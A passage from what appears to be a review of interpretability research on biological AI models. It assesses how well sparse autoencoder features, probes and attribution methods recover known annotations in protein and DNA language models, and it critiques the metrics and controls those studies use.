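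Each example was a legal game with one move replaced by an illegal one. For comparison, the same move was replaced with a different legal one. Linear probes trained on these examples separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94, so the activation contains a lot of information about legality.

The next question was whether a method without labels could detect the violations too. Cao and colleagues measured the distance between successive activations, which they call the *step length*, and compared it with the usual value at that point in a legal game:

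$$d_t = \|z_t - z_{t-1}\|_2, \qquad g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the activation at move $t$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the step length at that move in legal games. The minus sign gives short steps a high score. The final score for move $t$ is proportional to the average of $g$ over moves $t$ to $t+3$ minus its average over the previous four moves. It is high when the steps become unusually short from move $t$ on.

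On the raw activations, this score had an AUROC of 0.68. It worked best for moves that capture nothing (0.76) and worst for moves to occupied squares (0.60). Cao and colleagues then calculated the step length from the feature strengths of eight kinds of SAE, chosen to have similar numbers of active features. Several did better than the raw activations, and a Gated SAE did best, at about 0.75. Board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94 across the eight, so sparsity is a poor predictor of how well an SAE recovers the board.

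An AUROC of 0.75 is too low for a practical alarm. On the raw activations, the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones. Of 1,000 games the model generated itself, 885 contained no illegal moves. If the threshold worked equally well on those games, it would raise roughly 200 false alarms for each game's first illegal move that it caught. The alarm also needs the three moves after the one being checked, so it can't stop an illegal move before the model plays it.

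It isn't clear why illegal moves shorten the steps. The model may have less to update after a move that captures nothing, because most of the board stays the same. But then the signal should be clearest for moves to occupied squares, which change even less, and it is weakest there. The score also depends on the moves that follow, which come from the original game and may not make sense on the new board. That is also true of the legal replacements, so it can't easily explain the whole difference.

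Cao and colleagues state that they have shown only a correlation. They did not test whether changing the model's activations would make it play a particular kind of illegal move. It is therefore unknown whether the model uses the directions the probes found to choose its moves, or whether the step length is only a by-product.

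## How well sparse autoencoders recover annotated features of proteins

The answer keys for proteins are less complete than those for board games, but their labels cover chemistry, shape and function.

A protein language model treats a protein as a text written in amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. ESM-2, the family of models used in most of this research, learns by masked prediction, in which the model predicts a hidden 15% or so of the amino acids in a sequence from the rest. It receives no information about structure or function, but both affect which amino acids can appear where. For example, an amino acid that holds a zinc ion in place can rarely change without damaging the protein, so a model that recognises zinc-binding sites will predict that amino acid better. The smallest ESM-2 has 8 million parameters and six layers, and several studies use a larger version with 650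 million parameters.

### Swiss-Prot as an answer key

Studies usually compare sparse autoencoder features with annotations from Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt protein database that curators have reviewed. Some of these annotations mark single amino acids, such as those that bind a metal, take part in a chemical reaction or form a disulfide bond. Others mark helices, short motifs or whole domains. A related resource, InterPro, combines several databases and sorts proteins into families.

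Swiss-Prot labels are good evidence of a protein's properties, but a missing label is only weak evidence that a property is absent. Simon and Zou found a feature that activates on one conserved amino acid in a short motif called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label. The exception counted as a false positive, even though InterPro lists a Nudix motif for it. Simon and Zou found a similar gap in the labels for the peptidase S1 domain. Missing labels make precision look lower than it is, though a few hand-picked cases can't show by how much.

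### Counting features and counting labels

Simon and Zou's study, a 2024 preprint later published in *Nature Methods*, is still the main point of comparison. In one layer of the smallest ESM-2, Simon and Zou found 2,548 autoencoder features that matched protein annotations, compared with 46 of the raw activation dimensions, which they call neurons.

If 2,548 counts features, it is about a quarter of the 10,240 in the dictionary, yet Simon and Zou also say that fewer than 20% of features match a Swiss-Prot label. Both figures can be right if 2,548 counts pairs of features and labels, as the methods section suggests, or if the 20% is an average over layers. Either way, thousands of features match nothing in the database.

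In any one layer, features matched at most 143 of the 433 kinds of label. At least two-thirds therefore had no feature in that layer with an F1 above 0.5, even under the generous rule that a feature finds a domain if it fires anywhere inside it. Some of these labels may have a match in another layer, and a model this small may not represent others at all.

Matches also vary in how specific they are. Three features count equally as matching the label for beta barrels found in TonB-dependent receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.79 and 0.61. The first detects this kind of barrel, while the other two respond to beta barrels more generally.

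Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features and use the descriptions to predict each feature's peak activation in new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot annotations. But Claude could read each protein's database entry and didn't have to predict where in the protein the feature would activate. A description could therefore score well by naming the right protein family, without identifying the amino acids that activate the feature.

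Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) found a similar mixture in RumiFold, a version of the general-purpose language model Qwen3-8B that they trained to predict protein structures and answer questions about proteins. RumiFold receives each protein as activations from ESMC, a protein language model with 6 billion parameters. While predicting the structure, it stores a set of vectors for each amino acid, which it reads when it answers a question. Lu and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on these vectors. They labeled a feature only if it predicted that label on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. Under this rule, 13.7% of the features received a label, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary.

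The untrained dictionary shows that random combinations of a trained model's activations rarely match a label by chance. Measuring how many matches would remain if the model itself had learned nothing requires a different control, in which the model's weights are shuffled.

For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained an SAE on the ESMC activations that RumiFold receives. A larger share of its features received a label (21.3%), but they covered fewer distinct labels. Only 61 of 389 domains, motifs, binding sites and active sites had a dedicated feature, compared with 118 for RumiFold after training on protein function. Most of the labelled ESMC features detect protein families, and adding more of these doesn't provide features for active sites. The share of labelled features is therefore a poor measure of how much known biology an SAE has recovered.

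That share also depends heavily on the rule for counting a match. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) trained new SAEs on the smallest ESM-2 and tested whether the local shape of the protein chain predicts where a feature fires. From structures predicted by AlphaFold, they computed 44 descriptors of the 21 amino acids around each position, including how sharply the chain bends and twists. They used a classifier to predict each feature from these descriptors. In layer 4, the prediction was statistically significant for 92.8% of features, compared with 61.5% for InterPro labels scored per amino acid.

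"Significant" is a weak standard here. It means the classifier beat nearly all of 100 versions in which Setlur and colleagues shuffled the feature's active positions within each protein. Features fire on only about 1% of amino acids, so a classifier can do clearly better than chance and still be wrong most of the times it predicts that a feature is active. Shuffling also breaks up runs of neighbouring active positions, which probably makes the test easier to pass than shifting whole runs would, because shape changes gradually along the chain. The descriptors also include a rough measure of amino-acid composition, which an SAE can pick up even from a model with shuffled weights.

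Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that significance doesn't measure predictive strength. More usefully, they find that shape can separate features with the same database label, which suggests that some labels are too coarse to describe what a feature responds to.

*MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (Hou, Liu and Shen, 2025) used a smaller but more reliable set of annotations, the experimentally verified regions in the ELM database of short motifs. Its SAE, MotifAE, adds a loss term that encourages each feature to have similar strengths on nearby amino acids. On the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the best MotifAE feature for each of 270 motifs had a median AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a standard SAE.

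A feature can have a high AUROC for a motif without detecting the motif itself. One MotifAE feature matched 17 motifs, all at the end of the protein chain. It was active in 96% of proteins with a known motif there, but also in 39% of randomly chosen proteins. The feature seems to respond to something common near the end of the chain, which is enough to score well on every motif located there.

| SAE trained on | Study | Rule for a match | Features with a match | Labels with a match |
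|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | Simon and Zou | F1 above 0.5 | under 20% | 143 of 433 (33%) |
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters, layer 4 | Setlur and colleagues | any annotation beats shuffled positions | 93.5% | not counted |
| ESMC activations | Lu and colleagues | beats an untrained dictionary | 21.3% | 61 of 389 (16%) |
| RumiFold | Lu and colleagues | beats an untrained dictionary | 13.7% | 118 of 389 (30%) |
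| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | Hou and colleagues | AUROC above 0.9 | 0.4% | 114 of 270 (42%) |

The share of features with a match ranges from 0.4% to 93.5%, mainly because the matching rules and the lists of labels differ. The share of labels with a match varies much less and stays below half.

### Features for protein families

Many of the features that match annotations correspond to protein families. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained TopK SAEs on the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and tested whether each feature could identify the members of an InterPro family. They called a feature family-specific if its F1 for whole proteins was above 0.7. They first clustered the proteins by similarity so that large groups of near-identical proteins wouldn't dominate the result.

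A large subset of features passed. One fires strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down certain antibiotics, but only weakly on similar helices in other proteins. Others are more generic, such as one that responds to disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, in proteins from many families. Adams and colleagues found separate features for the start of a helix, for buried helices and for helices of a certain length, but no single feature for helices in general. A score for the label "helix" would therefore understate what the dictionary contains.

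The number of family features depended on the SAE as well as the model. It rose when fewer features could be active at once and when the dictionary was larger, and it peaked in the early to middle layers. We therefore can't use a count from one SAE to determine what share of ESM-2's own representation is about families.

The SAE features retained most of the useful information. Linear probes on them did about as well as probes on the plain activations at predicting where in the cell a protein is found, how well it withstands heat and whether hamster cells can produce it. The SAE features did slightly better at predicting helices and strands.

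Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, also found many features for protein families. According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, they expanded representations of about 480 numbers into some 20,000 features and had Claude compare each feature's activity with what biologists know about the proteins. The features most often encoded families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes. This agrees with Adams and colleagues, but the study surveyed what features describe and didn't measure how many known variables the SAE missed.

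### A 6-billion-parameter model and a structure predictor

In 2026, Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* presented a much larger dictionary project, with SAEs for ESMC and an atlas that applies their features to 6.8 billion proteins. The main SAE has 16,384 features, with 64 active for each amino acid, and GPT-5 wrote a description of every feature. But such descriptions can fail when tested on new proteins. In the SAE that Lu and colleagues trained on ESMC's final layer, only about a fifth of features had a label that held up.

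Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, tested whether Biohub's features carry information about function. They trained a linear classifier to assign microbial enzymes to 161 classes based on the reaction each enzyme speeds up. The classifier was right for 78.9% of test proteins when it used only which features were active, and for 85.6% when it also used their strengths. BLASTp, the standard program for finding related sequences, was right for 80.5%, counting as errors 123 proteins with no detectable relative in the training set. It was right for about 92% of the rest.

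These scores show that the features contain a lot of information about enzyme function. They don't show what the SAE contributed, because Hu and colleagues compared the features with BLASTp and short sequence fragments, not with ESMC's plain activations.

Results on structure predictors are weaker for function. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) studied Boltz-1, an open-source program similar to AlphaFold, and selected the best feature for each of 35 labels in each of 21 layers. The average F1 was 0.84 for types of amino acid (which the model receives as input), 0.67 for secondary structure such as helices and strands, and only 0.21 for Swiss-Prot functional labels.

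Amino-acid identity also largely explains which features looked coherent to an automated judge. Jedryszek and Crook showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 four stretches of protein on which a feature fires and one on which it doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Claude was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right 36% of the time. Of the 17 features that passed the test with Claude, 16 also passed with the rule.

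In a separate step, Claude wrote descriptions of features, and Jedryszek and Crook checked the descriptions of the 17 against curated annotations. Sixteen made a testable claim about biological context, and 11 of these claims held up even when the comparison included only amino acids of the type named. A few features reflected function. Four that fire on histidine or cysteine were 6 to 13 times as likely to fire on those amino acids where they bind zinc. Another detected 9 of the 23 copies of a motif found in kinases, and within proteins that had the motif it fired only on the motif's histidine. Such comparisons are much better evidence than a plain match with a label. None of these five features reappeared reliably when the SAE was retrained, so keeping only reproducible features would have discarded them. This is a reason not to require reappearance, even though it was useful in GPT-2.

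### Single features against single dimensions

Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, found almost no difference between SAE features and raw dimensions, although Simon and Zou's contrast between 2,548 and 46 suggests that SAE features are vastly better. They used Simon and Zou's published SAEs and 110 Swiss-Prot labels. For each label, they chose the best single unit on one half of the proteins and scored it on the other half. They compared SAE features with the raw dimensions, the neurons in the MLP part of the layer, and units from a *generative latent prior* (GLP), a diffusion model that learns what the network's activations look like by removing noise from them, without requiring sparsity.

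| Best single unit | Mean AUROC, ESM-2 with 8 million parameters | Mean AUROC, ESM-2 with 650 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GLP unit | 0.903 | 0.932 |
| SAE feature | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| MLP neuron | 0.877 | 0.850 |
| Raw dimension | 0.833 | 0.872 |

On the smaller model, SAE features were slightly better than raw dimensions and worse than MLP neurons. On the larger model, they tied with the raw dimensions.

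Hinjos and Urcelay's results contradict Simon and Zou's largely because the two papers score features differently. The tyrosine recombinase feature has an F1 of 1.0 under Simon and Zou's rule, but if it is simply on or off, its AUROC for amino acids inside the domain would be only about 0.51. Hinjos and Urcelay also fitted a small classifier to each unit, which can use strongly negative values that Simon and Zou's test ignores. Overall, SAE features appear much better than raw dimensions at precisely detecting a few positions, but no better at marking everything a label covers.

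The SAE usually retains the information behind the GLP's advantage but spreads it over several features, much as the chess dictionaries did with pieces. On the smaller model, a classifier that combined 20 SAE features matched the GLP unit on 94 of the 104 labels where the GLP had been ahead. On the larger model, it did so on 101 of 105.

### Changing features inside protein models

A close match between a feature and a label doesn't show that the model uses the feature. To test whether ESM-2 uses its features, Simon and Zou chose three that fire on the amino acid glycine when it repeats at every third position, as it does in collagen. They gave the model a sequence of seven amino acids with a glycine near the start and a hidden amino acid three positions later. Raising the three features on the visible glycine made the model more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position too. Features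 that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where Simon and Zou changed them. This is good evidence that the model uses the periodic features, though the pattern is very simple.

Adams and colleagues increased the activation of a family-specific feature and found that the model's predicted sequence changed least at evolutionarily conserved positions. They take this as a sign that the model represents what matters in the family. But the model's amino acid predictions also tend to be most confident at conserved positions, so many other disturbances might change them least too.

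Steering towards whole structures has mostly failed. For each of four structures, Hinjos and Urcelay held the feature with the highest F1 at a fixed value while ESM-2 rewrote short random sequences. They then predicted the structures of the rewritten sequences. Only helices became consistently more common. An apparent gain in coiled coils, which are helices wound around each other, was only an increase in helices. The zinc-finger feature was the best detector of the four, with an F1 of 0.907, but fixing its value never produced a zinc finger.

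Hinjos and Urcelay point out that a helix depends on amino acids within a short stretch of the chain, while the other structures need distant parts of the chain to fit together. Changing one feature in the same way at each position may not be precise enough to achieve that. So the failure doesn't prove that ESM-2 ignores its zinc-finger feature, but it does show that the feature that best detects a structure isn't necessarily good for controlling it.

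Removing features has given some positive results. When Setlur and colleagues removed features they had linked to a local shape, ESM-2's predictions of which amino acids touch each other shifted in the direction the shape suggested.

Lu and colleagues changed RumiFold's stored vectors directly rather than switching SAE features on or off. For each of five functions, they computed the average difference between the vectors of proteins with and without the function, then added it to the vectors of proteins that lacked the function. RumiFold's output then included the added function for 76% of proteins when it was RNA binding, but only 9% when it was ATP binding. The output also kept only 14 to 57% of the functions it had listed before the edit, compared with 84 to 89% after a random change of the same size.

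### Protein biology or family resemblance

Proteins in a family descend from a common ancestor and share long stretches of similar sequence. A feature that activates where kinases bind ATP could therefore represent ATP binding in general, or only the sequence typical of kinases at that site. Swiss-Prot labels are often not enough to tell which, because curators infer many of them from related proteins. A feature that only detected the family would almost inevitably match those labels.

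Several findings suggest that protein language models rely on memory. Adams and colleagues cite earlier research in which the models appeared to store common motifs and the contacts between them, not the physics of folding. They also cite a study which found that the probabilities these models assign to sequences stem from related proteins in the training data. In RumiFold, most labelled features detect families or domains, and only about one in a hundred is specific to a kind of site, such as the histidines that bind ubiquinone.

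RumiFold's answers also depend less on the chemistry than a biologist's would. Lu and colleagues took 1,448 enzymes and replaced the amino acids that carry out the reaction and two neighbours on each side. RumiFold still classified 68% of them as catalytic, presumably because the rest of the sequence still resembled an enzyme's. Its answer changed for the other 32%, compared with 3% when they replaced random amino acids. Restoring the original stored vectors only at those sites brought back 90% of the lost answers, so the model uses information about the site. Single mutations had little effect. Of those known to reduce or abolish an enzyme's activity, 12% changed the answer, compared with 7% of mutations with no known effect.

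Memorised protein families can't fully explain the SAE features' scores. Hinjos and Urcelay compared labelled amino acids with unlabelled ones from the same proteins, so a feature that responded only to the family would have scored about 0.5. The SAE features averaged 0.845 or more. A feature could still score well by responding to a memorised position within each family.

Transfer to unrelated proteins is a harder test. Hou and colleagues used mutation experiments on some protein domains to select 1,404 MotifAE features linked to stability. They then rebuilt ESM-2's activations from these features alone and predicted the effects of mutations in other domains, which shared less than 30% of their sequence with the first group. The median correlation with experiments was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for ESM-2 on the full set of domains. Some features must therefore carry information about stability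 that applies beyond one family.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) reports that mutations do more damage in laboratory tests when they silence a labelled feature at more positions. The researchers did not use the laboratory results to find the features. However, conservation within protein families could produce the same pattern, since mutations at conserved positions tend to be harmful.

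The enzyme results are similarly mixed. For the 123 proteins with no relative in the training set that BLASTp could find, Hu and colleagues' small classifier had the right class among its top five guesses 62% of the time. When they removed whole classes from training, the classifier picked the right broader reaction type, out of seven, 48% of the time. Always guessing the most common type would be right for about 23% of the full benchmark, so some features must be active in enzymes of different classes that carry out similar reactions. But ESMC, which produced the features, had already learned from billions of sequences, so the lack of relatives applies only to the classifier's training set.

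Memorising a protein family and learning its biology overlap, because evolution conserves the amino acids that a protein needs. A model that has memorised a family's conserved positions has therefore also learned where many of its functional sites are. Memorisation and biological knowledge lead to different predictions mainly when unrelated families have evolved the same chemistry. For example, subtilisin and the peptidase S1 family independently evolved the same arrangement of three catalytic amino acids. A feature that fired on those three amino acids in both, and not on similar ones elsewhere, would be strong evidence that the model represents the chemistry itself.

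Lu and colleagues provide some evidence on transfer between protein families, though it comes from probes rather than SAE features. They trained probes for 17 tasks that involve locating functional parts of proteins, using activations from either ESMC or a version of RumiFold trained only to predict structure. The RumiFold version was better on eight tasks and worse on two, which were locating active sites and conserved sites across families.

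## How well known elements of genomes and gene regulation are recovered

DNA models process text written in four letters, A, C, G and T, and biologists understand only part of it. A typical human gene consists of *exons*, which the cell keeps in the RNA copy it uses to make a protein, and *introns*, which it cuts out. The gene's *promoter* is the stretch of DNA where copying begins. *Transcription factors* are proteins that bind to short DNA sequences and switch genes on or off. The table ranks the labels based on this knowledge from most to least certain.

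| Label | Where it comes from | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| The letter at a position, or a mutation that researchers insert | The sequence itself | Exact |
| Exons, introns and genes for functional RNA | Curated genome annotation | High in well-studied genomes |
| Prophages (viral DNA inside bacterial genomes) | Databases and prediction programs | Fairly high, with gaps |
| Measured binding of a transcription factor | Experiments on particular types of cell | Good for those cells, less exact about the position |
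| Sequences that resemble a factor's usual binding site (its *motif*) | A search of the sequence | Low, because most matches are not bound |
| Regulatory links between genes | Published findings and experiments that silence genes | Lowest: incomplete, and many effects are indirect |

Motif matches are weak labels because motifs are short enough to occur often by chance. The factor GATA1 binds a motif of about six letters. If all four letters were equally common, a given six-letter sequence would occur on average once every $4^6 = 4{,}096$ positions, or over 700,000 times along one strand of the human genome.

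Regulatory DNA is also hard for a language model to learn. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* that evolution preserves a regulatory sequence's function more than its exact letters, so many different sequences can have the same function. Few of the letters affect that function, so a model trained to predict every letter learns mostly from the others. An SAE that finds exons but not binding sites may therefore accurately reflect what the model has learned.

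### Evo 2 and contrastive feature search

The best-known test of SAEs on DNA used Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners that predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, a 2025 preprint by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes two versions of the model, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion letters and another with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion.

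There was good evidence, independent of the SAE, that Evo 2 had learned how genes work. Cells read a gene in groups of three letters, called codons, and changing the third letter often doesn't change the protein. Evo 2 likewise gave mutations of the third letter a higher probability than mutations of the first two. Its predictions also reflected the fact that ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, use only one of the three usual stop codons, though this required 4,000 to 8,000 letters of surrounding sequence.

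The SAE was a BatchTopK model trained on 1 billion letters of DNA, half from bacteria and archaea and half from organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants and animals. According to *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026), which reuses it, the SAE turns the 4,096 numbers at layer 26 of the smaller Evo 2 into 32,768 features. Goodfire, the interpretability company that worked on the SAE, says in *Interpreting Evo 2* that layer 26 of 32 had the most interesting biological features on a first inspection. Choosing a layer this way is sensible for finding good examples, but those examples don't represent the model's layers in general.

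Asking a language model to describe each feature doesn't work well for DNA, because neither a chatbot nor a biologist can tell much from a list of bare sequences. Brixi and colleagues instead started from a labelled concept and looked for features that separate it from everything else, a method they call *contrastive feature search*. To find a feature for coding DNA, for example, one can average each feature's strength over coding positions $P$ and non-coding positions $N$, and take the difference:

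$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} f_i(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} f_i(x).$$

The features with the largest $\Delta_i$ are the candidates. Subtracting the second average removes features that are strongly active throughout the sample, such as one for bacterial DNA in general.

A feature with a large difference can still be a poor detector. Suppose one feature fires with strength 20 on a tenth of coding positions, another fires with strength 1 on all of them, and neither fires elsewhere. The first has a $\Delta_i$ of 2 but an F1 score of 0.18, while the second has a $\Delta_i$ of 1 and an F1 score of 1. The search also returns a top candidate every time, even for a concept the model has never learned. Goodfire therefore checked many of the matches with the adjusted F1 score that Simon and Zou developed for protein domains.

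In the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, the search found features for genes, the regions between them and two kinds of functional RNA. It also found features for helices and strands in the proteins that the DNA encodes. In human DNA, it found separate features for coding regions, introns, the first base of an exon and the last base of an exon. The coding feature also fires on bacterial genes.

Brixi and colleagues then used the exon and intron features to annotate the genome of the woolly mammoth, which was not in the training data. This was a fairly easy test of generalisation, because mammals share most of their genes.

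One feature fires on prophages, including an old, decayed one in *E. coli*. It also fires on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections. The feature still fired when Brixi and colleagues scrambled the spacers. They conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and hasn't simply memorised viral sequences. But to fire on scrambled spacers, the feature must be responding to their position among the CRISPR repeats, so "prophage" is an incomplete description. The feature also fired in regions that contain genes typical of prophages but that a prediction program had not marked as viral, so these would count as false alarms if the feature were scored against that program's labels.

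A feature for damaging mutations is better evidence, because its labels are exact. Brixi and colleagues inserted mutations into thousands of human coding sequences. They then searched for features that respond to the mutations, using a second SAE trained only on organisms with a cell nucleus. One feature fires mainly after premature stop codons and after frameshifts, which add or remove letters so that the cell misreads all later codons. Because no single letter reveals a frameshift, the model has to track the reading frame, much as a chess model has to track the pieces.

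The abstract of the later *Nature* version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), refers to representations "associated with" biological features, whereas the preprint's abstract refers to Evo 2 learning them. The more cautious published wording fits the evidence better, since these examples show when features are active, not whether Evo 2 uses them. Goodfire reported only early signs of success in steering Evo 2 with its features.

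### From selected examples to 55 concepts

Selected examples can't show how often the method fails. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML 2026, tested SAEs on Evo 2 against a benchmark of human genome annotations. SAE features did better than the model's raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations, and 26 of those 42 had an F1 above 0.7.

The result is too one-sided to be chance, even if some of the concepts overlap. But, as in Simon and Zou's comparison with neurons, the larger dictionary has more chances to match a label. An F1 of 0.7 is excellent for exon boundaries, which are very rare, but only slightly better than an always-on feature would score on a concept that is true at half of the tested positions.

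Features from intermediate layers recovered human annotations best, so layer 26, which is fairly late, may not have been the best choice for them. SAEs also recovered human elements better when their training data included several species and longer stretches of DNA. A low score from one SAE is therefore weak evidence that Evo 2 lacks a concept.

In a much smaller study, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) tested whether a compact model is enough to recover known elements. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the third layer of a small version of HyenaDNA, a model of the human genome. They then compared the features with transcription factor sites on chromosome 14 from JASPAR, a database of motifs. Some features matched single DNA letters and a few matched motifs, with fairly high precision but variable recall.

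The single-letter features show very little, because the letters are the model's input. Amino acids are likewise the input to a protein model, and Simon and Zou's features matched them even with shuffled weights. The motif features are more interesting, but a match with a JASPAR site only shows that a feature responds to a certain sequence, not that it distinguishes bound sites from unbound ones.

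### Motifs, GC content and species

Even a match with a motif can be misleading. Ali (2026), in *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, trained TopK SAEs on two DNA models and found that simple motif matching produced hundreds of false "transcription factor features". The main causes were repetitive DNA and *GC content*, the share of letters that are G or C. A feature that responds to any GC-rich stretch will seem to match every motif made mostly of G and C.

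Ali addressed this by comparing bound sites with unbound sequences of similar composition. He then removed individual features while the model ran and measured how its predictions changed. For three transcription factors in two models, 7 to 14 of the 15 features tested in each case passed. Features chosen at random or selected with scrambled binding labels did not. This is much stronger evidence than motif matching, though human cells have more than a thousand transcription factors and only three were tested.

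Models trained directly on regulatory measurements may be a better place to look for such features. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* applied SAEs to early layers of Borzoi, which predicts gene activity and related measurements from DNA, and found features for the motifs of transcription factors and RNA-binding proteins. This fits Nagai and colleagues' observation that models trained only on sequence often represent human regulatory regions less well than models trained on measurements.

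Some apparent errors turn out to be errors in the data. *Decode-gLM* trained SAEs on Nucleotide Transformer, another DNA model, and found features for over 100 kinds of annotation. One was for a regulatory element from cytomegalovirus, although the training data was supposed to exclude viral genomes. The researchers traced this to contamination in the reference databases, so the match was correct even though it contradicted the description of the training data.

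A small test suggests that species differences dominate the Evo 2 features. CAIRN Institute's *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (October 2026) trained simple classifiers on the SAE features of 1,500 snippets, each 200 letters long, from three plants and two mammals. The classifiers separated plant promoters from animal promoters perfectly. They separated promoters from the beginnings of genes much less consistently, with an AUROC of 0.889 in thale cress, 0.636 in rice, 0.545 in humans and 0.500 in mice.

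With 100 snippets of each kind, a useless classifier could easily score 0.545 by luck. The comparison is especially hard in mammals, where the beginning of a gene is often as rich in G and C as its promoter. The snippets were also very short for a model that can process a million letters at once.

The classifiers may also partly explain the weak results. CAIRN Institute found 3,565 features that differed between human and mouse promoters by more than 0.8 standard deviations. One such feature alone would typically give an AUROC of about 0.71, yet the classifier that used all the features reached only 0.774. The test didn't include the plain Evo 2 activations, so it can't show whether the SAE lost the information about promoters or Evo 2 never had it.

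### Five attribution methods on three genomic models

Most interpretability research on DNA uses *attribution methods*, which score how much each letter of the input contributed to a prediction. The saliency maps discussed earlier do the same for the pixels of an image. *Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026), another ICML paper, compared five of these methods on three DNA models trained to predict whether a transcription factor binds a sequence.

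*In silico* mutagenesis changes the sequence one letter at a time and reruns the model. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's predictions for many altered copies of the sequence. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients compare the sequence with a neutral baseline and divide the difference in the prediction among the letters. The Categorical Jacobian measures how changing one position affects the model's predictions at others, and Zhou and colleagues averaged these effects to get one score per position.

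Five transcription factors were chosen as tests of different difficulty. CTCF and MAX have clear motifs and were meant to be easy. SP1 binds in GC-rich regions and TBP in AT-rich regions, so a model might rely on the sequence's overall composition. GATA1 has a very short motif. The correct answers were binding sites from UniBind, a database based on experiments, for about 88,000 sequences.

The methods often disagreed. The average rank correlation between two methods' scores was at most 0.373, and for one pair it was slightly negative. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a serious warning, but low correlations are partly built into the measure. Suppose two methods agree perfectly on which share $p$ of the positions matters most, but order the positions at random within that group and within the rest. Their expected rank correlation is

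$$\rho = 3p(1-p),$$

which is only 0.27 when $p$ is a tenth. Two methods could therefore agree completely on where a motif is and still fall well below 0.4.

Overlap between two methods' 20 top-scoring positions is a better measure. The closest pair, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, had a Jaccard similarity of 0.494. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared positions divided by the number that appear on either list, so two lists of 20 with 13 positions in common score 13/27, or 0.48. These two methods therefore shared about two-thirds of their top positions, although Zhou and colleagues interpret the score as agreement on fewer than half.

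Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the scores reflect what the model relies on. They masked positions in order of importance and recorded how quickly the predicted probability of binding fell. *In silico* mutagenesis and Integrated Gradients did relatively well, but no method was consistently best. For SP1 and TBP, the average probability over the procedure was close to 1 with every method, so the model must have kept predicting binding even when most of the sequence was masked. It may have relied on overall composition, which a small unmasked part of the sequence still shows.

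The final test compared the scores with the known binding sites. For each sequence, Zhou and colleagues found the motif-length stretch with the highest total score and measured how much of the real site it covered. In Nucleotide Transformer v3, the median overlap was above 0.5 for CTCF with all five methods. The median was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 for GATA1 and MAX, one of the supposedly easy cases. For SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero in nearly all sequences.

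Some of this may reflect what the models learned rather than faults in the attribution methods. Zhou and colleagues matched the unbound sequences to the bound ones by chromosome and length, but do not describe matching them by GC content. A model could therefore learn to recognise SP1 regions by their GC content, and an attribution method that pointed away from the binding site would then be describing that model correctly.

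The number of annotated sites supports the same conclusion. If half of the sequences for each factor are bound, about 83% of the bound CTCF sequences have an annotated site, compared with 23% for SP1 and 11% for TBP. A site that UniBind records in only one of nine bound TBP sequences would be of little use to a model trained to recognise all of them. UniBind can therefore be accurate about where TBP binds and still be an unsuitable reference for checking what the model does.

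### Guidelines for better tests

Even so, a few good examples are not enough, since some sequences in the audit had excellent overlap while most for the same factor had none. Zhou and colleagues also surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025, using a language model to extract the details. In a manual check of 100 papers, the extracted details were right 98% of the time. Of the surveyed papers, 86% used only one interpretability method, nearly half judged the results by eye and 2.8% tested them in a laboratory. Most reported one to three successful examples. The search terms were broad enough to include many papers on proteins and gene activity, so these figures describe a much wider field than DNA language models.

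The resulting guidelines have three levels of effort. At the lowest level, researchers should use at least three methods of different types and report how well the methods agree. They should also include controls such as random scores and shuffled sequences, choose their measures in advance, report results for all test cases, and say how they selected any examples they show.

Researchers with more computing time should mask the positions a method marks as important and compare the effect with that of masking random positions. They should also repeat the tests on different kinds of sequence, such as GC-rich and AT-rich regions. For laboratory tests, Zhou and colleagues recommend choosing targets at random from the whole range of scores, registering those targets beforehand and reporting every failure.

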